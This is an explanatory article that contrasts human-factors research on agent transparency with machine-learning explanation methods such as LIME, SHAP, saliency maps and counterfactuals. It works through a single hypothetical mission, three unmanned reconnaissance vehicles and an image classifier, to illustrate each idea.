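# Agent transparency and explainable AI: two research traditions and how they are confused

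## Two different questions about a machine teammate

Agent transparency and explainable AI are two bodies of research on how people come to understand machines that act or decide partly on their own. Agent transparency belongs to human factors, the field that studies how well equipment suits the people who use it. It examines how well an interface lets an operator grasp an agent's intent, plans, reasoning, performance and likely future. Explainable AI, or XAI, belongs to machine learning, where programmers fit a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. It develops methods for showing people why a learned model produced a given output or behaves as it does. The two are easy to confuse because both aim to make machines understandable.

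For example, an operator might supervise three unmanned vehicles on a reconnaissance mission. A software agent, a program that pursues goals and reacts to its surroundings with some independence, recommends routes for the vehicles. An image classifier, a learned model that assigns labels to images, marks traffic in the camera images as car, truck or tank.

Halfway through the mission, one of the three vehicles leaves the road and heads for a dry riverbed. The operator wants to know what it is doing and what it will do next. A useful answer might be that rubble blocks the bridge ahead, that the vehicle will follow the riverbed for two kilometres and rejoin the road in about ten minutes, and that the estimate is rough because the map of the far bank is old. The operator will need a new answer a few minutes later. Meanwhile, the classifier has labelled a shape under some trees "truck", and the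 operator wants to know why. This answer won't go out of date, because it explains a computation that has already finished. It might be a heat map over the picture, brightest where the pixels counted most towards the label. Perhaps the bright patch falls on tyre tracks beside the shape and hardly touches the shape itself. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't help the operator predict where the vehicle in the riverbed is going.

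The two questions do not divide neatly into "what" and "why", because people use "why" for both, and much of the later confusion starts there. Earl Wiener, who watched airline crews as automated flight controls first came into service, found that pilots wanted to know what the equipment was doing, why, how they had got into their present situation and what would happen next. Barshi, Degani and colleagues repeat Wiener's list in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* and add that pilots in modern cockpits still ask these questions. The answer to a pilot's "why" is usually a mode or a plan (the aircraft is descending because someone selected a descent), while the "why" about the truck concerns what a trained model computed from pixels.

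### Supervisory control

The operator in the example never steers. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes this kind of work as supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and steps in when necessary, while a computer handles the fine control through its own sensors and motors. The term comes from an analogy with managing people, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Even an elevator operator who pushes the "door open" button on seeing a passenger about to enter is supervising an automatic door.

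Sheridan and Hennessy break the work into a cycle of five steps. On the reconnaissance mission, the operator plans which ground to cover, instructs the computer, monitors its execution and makes small adjustments, intervenes when automatic control is no longer adequate, and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, returning from intervening to instructing takes longer, and learning feeds back into planning only over long periods. A question about the vehicle's next thirty seconds therefore belongs to monitoring, while a question about why the classifier keeps finding trucks under trees can usually wait until the learning step, unless the operator is about to act on the label.

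No supervisor can follow everything that happens in a complex, partly independent system. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted a good system to provide exactly the information a particular decision requires, in the form easiest to understand. They also wanted it to draw attention to failures and show the likely results of the alternatives. These requirements make up most of a specification for a transparency display, but they don't explain how to find out what information a decision requires, which is the hard part.

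In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, published the same year, Sheridan (1984) distinguished supervised machines from decision aids, which are programs that answer a person's questions and give advice. He did not count the early expert systems for medical diagnosis and geological prospecting as supervisory control, because they were decision aids, and he noted that they were used for important decisions made without time pressure. By then, engineers were planning to install decision aids in nuclear power plants, where time is short and lives are at risk. The reconnaissance console, a later example, also combines supervision with a decision aid, since one person supervises moving machines and, on the same screen, weighs a program's advice about what a picture contains.

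### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

The supervisor must maintain situation awareness (SA). The psychologist and engineer Mica Endsley proposed the standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts it. It has three levels: perceiving the elements in the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status in the near future. An operator who sees that the vehicle has left the road has the first level. Understanding that it is going round a blocked bridge is the second, and expecting it to lose radio contact between the banks is the third. An operator can have the first level without the others. The SAT model, a framework for deciding what an agent should display, takes its three levels from this scheme.

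The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, many of them military, in which SA predicted performance. This count includes only positive results, so it doesn't show how often researchers looked for the link and didn't find it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reports a second meta-analysis that is more relevant to testing a display. Across 37 studies, objective measures of SA correlated very poorly with people's own ratings. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their SA, while 45% said it made them more complacent. Experimenters therefore need to test what operators know, for instance by asking where each vehicle is heading, rather than rely on how well informed operators feel.

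Automation tends to reduce SA. People who only monitor a system lose track of it, and they are slow to recover when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this out-of-the-loop problem in industrial plants and flight decks. It starts from laboratory work on vigilance, which had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use. Knowledge of a plant's current state takes time to build, so operators working by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once has no such preparation, even though something has just gone wrong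 and the job demands more skill than usual.

A well-known aviation case is similar. In 1985 an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames missing feedback rather than automation itself. Norman suggests that if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot, the first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have begun looking for the cause. The crew technically had the information all along, because the autopilot turned the same control wheel that the pilots used, but nobody noticed the wheel.

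Norman also cites a case without automation, a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach to landing. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. On this reading, silence from a human colleague is as harmful as silence from a machine. But first officers were also reluctant to take control from a captain, which weakens the comparison because rank has no obvious counterpart in an autopilot.

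Bainbridge and Norman differ over how much a display can help. For Norman, the problem is the machine's silence, so a machine that reports what it is doing should largely solve it. Bainbridge is less hopeful, because operators will not watch even a good screen when the chance of a failure is very low. Endsley's later "automation conundrum" generalises this worry. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice something critical and take over in time. On the reconnaissance mission, even a perfect account of the detour would not help an operator who had spent twenty minutes looking at something else.

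### Mental models and calibrated trust

Situation awareness concerns the present moment, while a mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works. The National Academies treat the mental model as the fairly stable background against which people keep updating their picture of the situation. For example, an operator's mental model might include the fact that the vehicles turn for home when their batteries fall below 25%. Knowing that one vehicle's battery is now at 27% is part of the operator's situation awareness. The operator needs both to predict that this vehicle will soon turn for home.

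In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) describe automation surprises, events in which an automated system does something its users don't expect. They drew on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, and repeatedly heard the questions "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" The risk of a surprise was greatest when automated systems acted without an immediately preceding instruction, when users had gaps in their mental models, and when feedback about the system's present and future behaviour was weak. Crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, when it flew through its target altitude without levelling off or passed the point where it should have begun to descend. By then there might be little time left to recover.

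Learned models make the lasting kind of understanding harder to get. Endsley points out that they contain no distinct rules for a user to study, so people build their picture of the system from experience, often wrongly. A model that keeps learning can also change its behaviour after the user has formed an accurate view of it.

Trust matters because nobody can check everything. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, so the operator relies on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, as when the operator accepts every "truck" label although the classifier does badly in shade. Disuse is rejecting a capability that the automation has, as when the operator inspects every picture by eye although the labels are nearly always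 correct on open ground.

People act on how trustworthy a system seems, even when that impression is wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy made this point in 1984 and warned that an operator who lacks trust may spend much extra time checking low-level functions. They also doubted that showing people more of a system's workings would necessarily make them trust it more. They mentioned an experiment in which relative novices handed a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. On the calibrated view, raising trust is the wrong goal anyway, because a display that exposes a poor classifier should lower the operator's trust in it.

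### Where the two traditions began

The human factors tradition grew out of the automated cockpits and control rooms of the 1980s. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener judged that cockpit automation had advanced for a decade faster than the profession could understand how the human job was changing. The tradition's founders came from several disciplines: Sheridan from mechanical engineering, Bainbridge from psychology, Norman from cognitive science, and Sarter and Woods from cognitive systems engineering, which treats people and their tools as one system. They wrote for journals such as *Human Factors* and *Ergonomics*, though Bainbridge's paper appeared in the control engineers' journal *Automatica*. Much of the funding was public, and a good deal of it was military. NASA funded Norman's work and that of Sarter and Woods. The sponsors of the committee behind Sheridan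 and Hennessy's report included NASA, the National Science Foundation, and the research offices of the US Army, Navy and Air Force. That report already used "transparency" to mean a user's ability to "see through" to the workings of a system.

Explainable AI took shape as a field after about 2012, when deep neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images. Engineers had written the rules of earlier AI systems by hand and could read them. With a trained network, as Endsley notes, even the developers often do not know which features of a situation it uses. This problem was not new (Huang and Endsley published a method for extracting readable rules from learned systems in 1997), but now it affected widely used products. The researchers who took it up were mostly computer scientists and statisticians. They published more at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML than in journals,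 and many worked for technology companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, brought in defence money with its Explainable AI program, announced in August 2016. Researchers in the older tradition, agent transparency, noticed the program at once. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites it in the opening paragraph as a sign of how much it matters that people can understand intelligent systems, then describes experiments with operator displays.

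## What human factors models say an operator should be shown

Sheridan and Hennessy did not specify how a designer should work out what information a supervisor needs to make a decision. Human factors researchers have since proposed several models of transparency, most of which are organised lists of what an operator should know about an automated system.

One such list comes from research on trust, where Lee and See held that people base their trust in automation on its purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built the system for, and whether people are using it that way. Process is how the system works, and in particular whether its algorithm suits the task. Performance is how reliably and predictably it does its job. The purpose of the unmanned vehicle that left the road is to watch a stretch of that road for traffic. Its route planner looks for the fastest passable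 path on a stored map (process), and so far it has nearly always arrived on time (performance). An operator who knew only that it had a good record would have no reason to worry about the riverbed, but one who also knew about the stored map would, because the map of the far bank is old.

### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) combined these three headings with Endsley's levels of situation awareness and the belief-desire-intention framework from computer science. Agents programmed under that framework store their information about the world, their goals and their chosen plan as separate items in memory. This suits a route-planning agent, which has a goal and constraints that a display can show, better than an image classifier, which has only the numerical weights it acquired in training.

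Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, phrases each level of the model as a question. The Level 1 question is what is going on and what the agent is trying to achieve. When the vehicle turns off the road, the display might read "Vehicle 2: taking riverbed to checkpoint 4" next to its position, speed and battery charge, and the map would show the route. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype control station that drew possible routes as dashed lines and made them solid once the operator had confirmed the plan, so the line style also showed whether the decision was still open.

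Level 2 covers why the agent is doing it, such as "Bridge blocked by rubble. Ford to the north too deep." Constraints like these are often harder to draw than routes. Chen and colleagues borrow several symbols from Kilgore and Voshell, who proposed drawing a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can reach the target and more opaque the better it suits the task. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle can then see from its large, faint icon that it is poorly suited to the task. A grid of blocks can represent the whole fuel supply, with each block coloured by the part of the plan that will use it and a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. The operator can then quickly see whether a detour would push the supply past that line.

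For a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, the same laboratory laid icons over a satellite view to mark what the robot needed, what might harm it and what would help it. On the reconnaissance map, a blue radio mast could mark the part of the riverbed where the agent lacks data on signal strength. A hazard icon could mark rough gravel where the motor may overheat, and a green eye could mark places where nothing blocks the camera's view.

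Level 3 covers what the operator should expect, such as "Back on road in 8–14 min. Radio contact may drop." The projected path could widen into a band where the agent's prediction is uncertain. A short list beside the map could colour each information source by its reliability, with the weather report in green and the old map in red.

Uncertainty belongs to this level in the 2014 model, and it is difficult to display because people read probabilities badly. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but in odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend ranges and graphics over single numbers. They also advise designers of military displays to state the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. But they report, citing Kahneman and Tversky, that people gamble more when a choice concerns losses rather than gains, so "80% chance of arriving" and "20% chance of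 getting stuck" could lead the same operator to choose different routes.

The SAT model numbers its levels as Endsley does, but it doesn't keep her hierarchy. In her scheme, comprehension depends on perception, and projection depends on comprehension. The SAT levels are separate kinds of information, and an operator may not need all of them. An operator with ten seconds to stop the vehicle can decide from what it is doing and what will probably happen, without knowing the reasons for its action.

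Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether operators accept good advice (correct use) and refuse bad advice (correct rejection). They also list cases where the operator rightly refuses bad advice but chooses an alternative that also fails, which a simple count of acceptances and refusals would miss. Suppose the riverbed is impassable. An operator might rightly distrust the plan but send the vehicle to the ford instead, where it still gets stuck. Avoiding that mistake takes knowledge of the constraints, which is the best argument for showing Level 2.

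### Two-way transparency

A year before the SAT model appeared, Lyons argued in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013) that researchers were using the word "transparency" too narrowly, to mean explanations of odd behaviour or reliability figures. Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, proposed six "models", meaning bodies of knowledge that a person should have about a robot. Four concern the robot and its surroundings, and the other two concern what the robot has registered about its human partner. The examples in this table come from the reconnaissance mission.

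| Lyons's model | What the operator should know | Example | Where to convey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why the robot exists and what general rules govern it | The vehicle may refuse an order to enter deep water | Training |
| Task | Its current goal, progress, abilities and errors | Detour half complete; camera unreliable in dust | Joint exercises, display |
| Analytical | The principles behind its decisions | The planner combines a stored map with laser readings | Training, display |
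| Environment | The terrain, weather, threats and time limits it has detected | Loose gravel between high banks | Joint exercises, display |
| Teamwork | Who does what, and how much autonomy the robot has now | The vehicle chooses detours; the operator chooses destinations | Joint exercises, display |
| Human state | What the robot has registered about the person's workload, stress or fatigue | Operator busy, so routine messages wait | Joint exercises |

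The analytical model comes closest to explainable AI, but it covers general principles, while a heat map explains one output. Lyons gives the example of a robot that finds emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can foresee errors that no explanation of a single past decision would have warned of. If they learn that someone has tampered with the ground sensors, they can take over the navigation before the robot makes a visible mistake.

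Lyons says that much of this knowledge should come from training. He therefore advises caution about the results of the many experiments that give novices a brief session with an unfamiliar robot, because people who understood the robot well might see it and rely on it quite differently. His paper proposes the six models but does not test them.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extended the SAT model in a similar direction in 2018. The revised model adds information about teamwork, such as each partner's role and abilities, and makes transparency two-way. The person should understand the agent's goals, reasoning and predictions, and the agent needs data on the person's intentions and constraints. It also treats the three levels as parts of a loop. Choosing the riverbed changes which constraints matter and which outcomes are possible.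 If the vehicle then sinks into mud and progresses more slowly than predicted, the agent makes a new plan, with new reasons and predictions. A display that updated the route but kept the old arrival time would mislead the operator.

The operator can also intervene at each level. For example, the agent might show that it is avoiding the open ground east of the river because of a reported firing position. An operator who knows from a newer intelligence report that the position is empty can tell the agent to ignore it. Without the Level 2 display, the operator might never have learned that an obsolete constraint was shaping the route. Letting operators correct the agent is a stronger reason to show its reasoning than reassuring them, but in 2018 this benefit was still a hypothesis. The experiments published with the revision mostly concerned information flowing from agent to person, and tests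 of the two-way version were left to later studies.

Research on joint activity, which studies how partners coordinate when each depends on the other, leads to similar requirements. In 2014, Johnson and colleagues set out a framework called coactive design, in which each partner should be observable, predictable and directable. The operator must be able to see what the vehicle is doing, anticipate its next move well enough to plan around it, and change its course. In 2016, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed low observability, predictability and directability among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems.

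Definitions of transparency often leave out directability, the operator's ability to change what the system does. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of work on robots that share control with people, identifies observability and predictability as one of the most common meanings of the term. But a supervisor who can see a vehicle driving into a river and predict when it will flood cannot supervise it without a way to stop it. Better explanations of the vehicle's behaviour would not give the supervisor that control.

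### Seeing into and seeing through

The models so far treat transparency as looking into the machine. Designers of remotely operated equipment and computer networks use the word to mean nearly the opposite. They call a tool transparent when it works so smoothly that its users stop noticing it and seem to deal with the task directly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), written for the US nuclear industry, calls the human factors sense "seeing-into" transparency and the other "seeing-through" transparency. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, finds a similar ambiguity in calls for transparent AI.

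Even the labels can mislead, because Sheridan and Hennessy used "see through" to mean what Skraaning and colleagues call seeing into. Skraaning and colleagues would rather call that quality "apparency", a term they credit to Sheridan and Verplank (1978).

Seeing-through design is often the better choice. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid silently, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works. Likewise, an operator supervising three reconnaissance vehicles gains nothing from a report on how well each wheel grips loose gravel. But silent compensation also hid the failing engine of the China Airlines 747. A function can safely stay hidden only while it works without the operator's help, so the operator should at least see when it is approaching its limits. Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance for choosing between the two principles. They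 suggest a compromise, a "translucent box" that gives useful but limited insight into the automation, though they knew of no method for designing one.

### Starting from the operator's decisions

Human factors practitioners decide what to display by studying the operator's work before they design the screen. Endsley's method for this is goal-directed task analysis. Analysts interview experienced operators and break the job into goals and subgoals. Under each subgoal they list the decisions an operator has to make, and under each decision the information it requires, sorted into perception, comprehension and projection.

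On the reconnaissance mission, one goal might be to report all traffic on the road before a convoy uses it. When the vehicle enters the riverbed, the operator must decide whether to wait for it or give its stretch of road to another vehicle. To decide, the operator needs to know when the vehicle will return, how uncertain that time is, and the position and battery charge of the other two vehicles. The operator doesn't need a description of the planner's search algorithm.

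The same procedure works for the classifier. The operator must decide whether to report the shape under the trees as a truck or send a vehicle for a closer look. To decide, the operator needs to know how often the label "truck" is right in shade, how long a closer look would take and how much harm a false report would do. A heat map belongs on the screen only if it could change that decision. It might do so if the operator saw that the label rested on tyre tracks and knew how to interpret that. A developer who started from the algorithm would instead ask what information can be extracted from the network, and might fill the screen with heat maps while leaving out the error rate in shade.

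Task analysis also identifies the context an operator needs to interpret a robot's actions. Lyons divides a search-and-rescue flight into seven stages, from locating the emergency to returning to base. A robot hovering over one spot is doing its job if it is at the stage of checking a victim for signs of life, but something has probably gone wrong if it should be flying home. The operator can tell these cases apart from the name of the current stage alone. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest using the task hierarchy to choose the basic variables and showing each against its limits, for example the remaining fuel as a share of the tank.

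The method has weaknesses. An analysis may show that operators need information that nobody has, such as an error rate in shade that the developers never measured. The method also relies on what experienced operators can describe, but a new kind of agent requires decisions that no operator has yet faced.

### What the models leave open

*A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compares four models as guides to what designers should disclose about automation, and how and when to disclose it. Both researchers belong to a group that has criticised the SAT model in particular. Skraaning and colleagues summarise the group's objections as weak conceptual foundations, ambiguous content and structure, overreaching claims and unconvincing early tests.

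The ambiguity between levels is easy to confirm. Chen and colleagues list an agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They put the symbols for a lost radio link under Level 2, the level for reasons, although these symbols show where contact was lost, where the vehicle was heading and where it will go next. On the squad robot's display, the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning counted as Level 1, and the top "motivator" behind its actions counted as Level 2. This matters little to a designer who uses the model as a checklist, since an item is useful under either heading, but it is a serious problem for researchers, because two experiments that each "add Level 2" may have added different information.

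How much to show is also unsettled. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase workload unless good graphics or calculations done by the agent offset it. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, could not establish from the early experiments how much information operators needed or what type. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) found little evidence that transparency is a generalisable design principle. One possible solution, from the 2018 revision of the SAT model, is to let operators tell the agent what they need. But *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that people who could choose their own level of transparency used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

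What a system should show also depends on its audience. Chen lists the different needs of a system's users and evaluators as an open problem, and a standards project of the engineering body IEEE distinguishes five audiences: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public. A heat map that distracts an operator during a mission may be what an accident investigator needs afterward.

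Lyons already left part of the work of explaining the machine to training, and the human factors researcher Christopher Miller has proposed moving much more of it from the moment of action to planning beforehand and debriefing afterwards. This works best when the machine does not change. Chen asks how an interface should convey abilities that a learning system has only just acquired. If the route planner has learned since the last exercise to cross water it used to avoid, an operator who sees the vehicle heading for the ford may mistake a sound plan for a fault.

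## What machine-learning explanation methods compute

The human factors models start from the operator's task and do not specify how to get the required information out of a learned system. Explanation methods start from a machine-learning model, usually together with one of its outputs, and compute something from it, such as a set of weights or an altered input. What a person can learn from an explanation depends on what that computation describes.

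### Rule traces

Early explanation programs had an easier task because the rules they displayed had been written by people. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections by applying if-then rules collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program recorded which goals it had pursued and which rules had succeeded or failed. In one sample consultation, the program displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. Laboratory results have already established three properties of the organism. Under this rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of gut bacteria. The physician can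 then type HOW to see where any of those three facts came from. For one of them, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered earlier.

A trace like MYCIN's describes the computation accurately because it lists the rules that ran. A physician could also consult it while the program was running to find out what MYCIN was determining at that point.

The trace did not include the reasons behind the rules. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but the program did not contain the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth (Clancey, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). MYCIN often asked one question before another only because someone had entered the rules in that order. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review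 written for DARPA's program, recounts how researchers came to reject the idea that a recap of a program's steps is a sufficient explanation.

### A simple model fitted around one output

Suppose the classifier on the reconnaissance mission receives both a thermal image and an ordinary image of the object under the trees. Its score for "truck" depends on two cues, heat from an engine and a truck-like shape. The score is 0.9 with both cues, 0.5 with heat only, 0.4 with shape only, and 0.2 with neither.

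LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds an explanation from trials like these, without any access to the model's internal workings. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels and make many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. They run the classifier on every copy and give more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally, they fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's scores from the patches present. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

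Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the classifier's score for the altered copy z, π(z) is the weight for closeness to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the number of patches in the explanation.

With two cues, there are four possible copies. If the weight halves for each missing cue, the best fit is g = 0.11 + 0.43 × heat + 0.33 × shape, where each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the original image this gives 0.88, slightly below the true 0.9. The operator would see the coefficients 0.43 and 0.33, which describe a stand-in for the classifier that is roughly right for images close to this one.

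Even a rough stand-in can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. Using LIME, they found that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The word has nothing to do with either subject, so the classifier would have been less accurate on other texts.

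Ribeiro and colleagues also note that LIME cannot explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because no list of patches can express the reason. LIME was also slow, taking them about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. They considered the method fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies that sampling step as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

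### Heat maps

A heat map over a picture can come from several different computations. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measure sensitivity. They run the image through the network and then, in a single backward pass, calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score S for the chosen class:

w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at the image in question

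The brightness of a pixel on the map is the largest absolute value of w across its colour channels. The absolute value discards the sign, so a bright pixel on the map does not show whether brightening that pixel in the image would raise or lower the score. Sensitivity can also differ from importance. If the engine is already so hot that a little more heat would not affect the score, the map is dark there, even though the heat produced the label.

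Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents Grad-CAM as an alternative that uses a late layer of the network. Each channel in that layer is a coarse grid showing how strongly some learned feature is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each channel to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a soft blob that usually corresponds better to a class of object than single pixels do.

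Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output and pass it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. A unit k with relevance R(k) gives each unit i that feeds into it the share

R(i←k) = R(k) × a(i)w(i,k) / Σ a(h)w(h,k)

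where a is a unit's activation, w is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum covers all the units h that feed into k. Suppose a unit with relevance 0.9 received inputs of 3, 1 and −1, which sum to 3. Their shares are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3, so the third input counts as evidence against the label. Bach and colleagues note that many other ways of sharing would also keep the total constant, and that a constant total does not guarantee a meaningful map.

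### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the members could join. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses this method, under the name SHAP, to divide credit for a model's prediction among its inputs.

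For the object under the trees there are two orders:

| Order | Heat adds | Shape adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, then shape | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Shape, then heat | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Heat earns 0.4 and shape 0.3, which together make up the whole rise of 0.7 from the base score of 0.2 to the final 0.9. For M features, the share of feature i is

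φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features and |S| is the number of features in the set. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Twenty patches already have more than a million combinations, so programs estimate the values from a sample.

LIME's coefficients added up to 0.77, more than the actual rise. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the shares must add up to the output, absent features must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more in every combination. They also show that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a particular set of weights instead of those Ribeiro and colleagues chose.

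The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Every patch of an image contains something, so the programmer has to choose what to put in place of a removed feature. In the example, the score of 0.5 for "heat only" came from greying out the shape. If the programmer had painted in bare riverbed instead and the score had been 0.3, heat's value would have been 0.3 and shape's 0.4, reversing their order. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists several such choices, which give different values for the same prediction.

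Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using another common choice, which is to average the model's output over the cases that fit the known features. A feature the model never uses can then receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. *The Explanation Game* (2019) constructs a simple model in which SHAP gives substantial credit to an irrelevant feature. An operator who saw such a result might blame the wrong sensor.

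### Counterfactual explanations

Some explanations identify a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. This tells the applicant what to change without describing how the model works. Wachter and colleagues prefer this method to local approximations of the model, such as LIME's, which they found could give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even for a function of one variable.

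To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. If the console displays "truck" only for scores above 0.6, two counterfactuals are available in the running example. Without the heat the score would have been 0.4, and without the shape 0.5, so either change would have removed the label.

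The counterfactual that a search finds depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tested a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With ordinary squared distance and race restricted to its two coded values, the search produced impossible earlier grades, such as an average of −1.6. Scaling each variable by its spread kept the grades within a sensible range. The counterfactuals for Black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

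Wachter and colleagues advise caution in using counterfactuals for images. The smallest change that removes the label "truck" may be a set of pixel changes too small for a person to see, and the altered picture may not resemble anything a camera would record. Counterfactuals are more useful when the inputs are few and their meaning is obvious, as in the loan case.

### Explaining a learned policy

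Choosing the riverbed is one step in a longer series of actions, so it calls for a different kind of explanation. Suppose the vehicle learned to choose routes by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts its behavior based on the numerical rewards it receives. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. Many such programs also learn an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards.

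In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into named parts and train a separate estimate for each. The estimates add up to Q, and the program chooses the action with the highest total. At the blocked bridge, the estimates might be as follows, with losses as negative numbers:

| Action | Travel time | Getting stuck | Lost radio contact | Total |
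|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the riverbed | −10 | −6 | −4 | −20 |
| Take the northern ford | −7 | −16 | −1 | −24 |
| Difference | −3 | +10 | −3 | +4 |

The bottom row is the explanation. The riverbed is slower and worse for radio contact, but the lower risk of getting stuck outweighs both. This comes close to Level 2 of the SAT model, which covers the agent's reasoning, and it uses the numbers that determined the choice. Those numbers are still estimates and could be badly wrong if the simulated riverbed was firmer than the real one.

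Policy summaries describe a policy's behaviour over many situations. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects short clips of situations where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. This gap is much larger at a flooded crossing than on an open road. An operator who watched these clips before the mission could form a mental model of how the vehicle usually behaves at crossings.

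### What the operator still does not know

During the mission, the operator's console shows that heat contributed 0.4 to the label and shape 0.3. These numbers don't include the vehicle's plan or next action, because a separate program chose the route. The reward decomposition comes closer to describing the plan because it estimates the consequences of a choice, but it doesn't give a route or arrival time.

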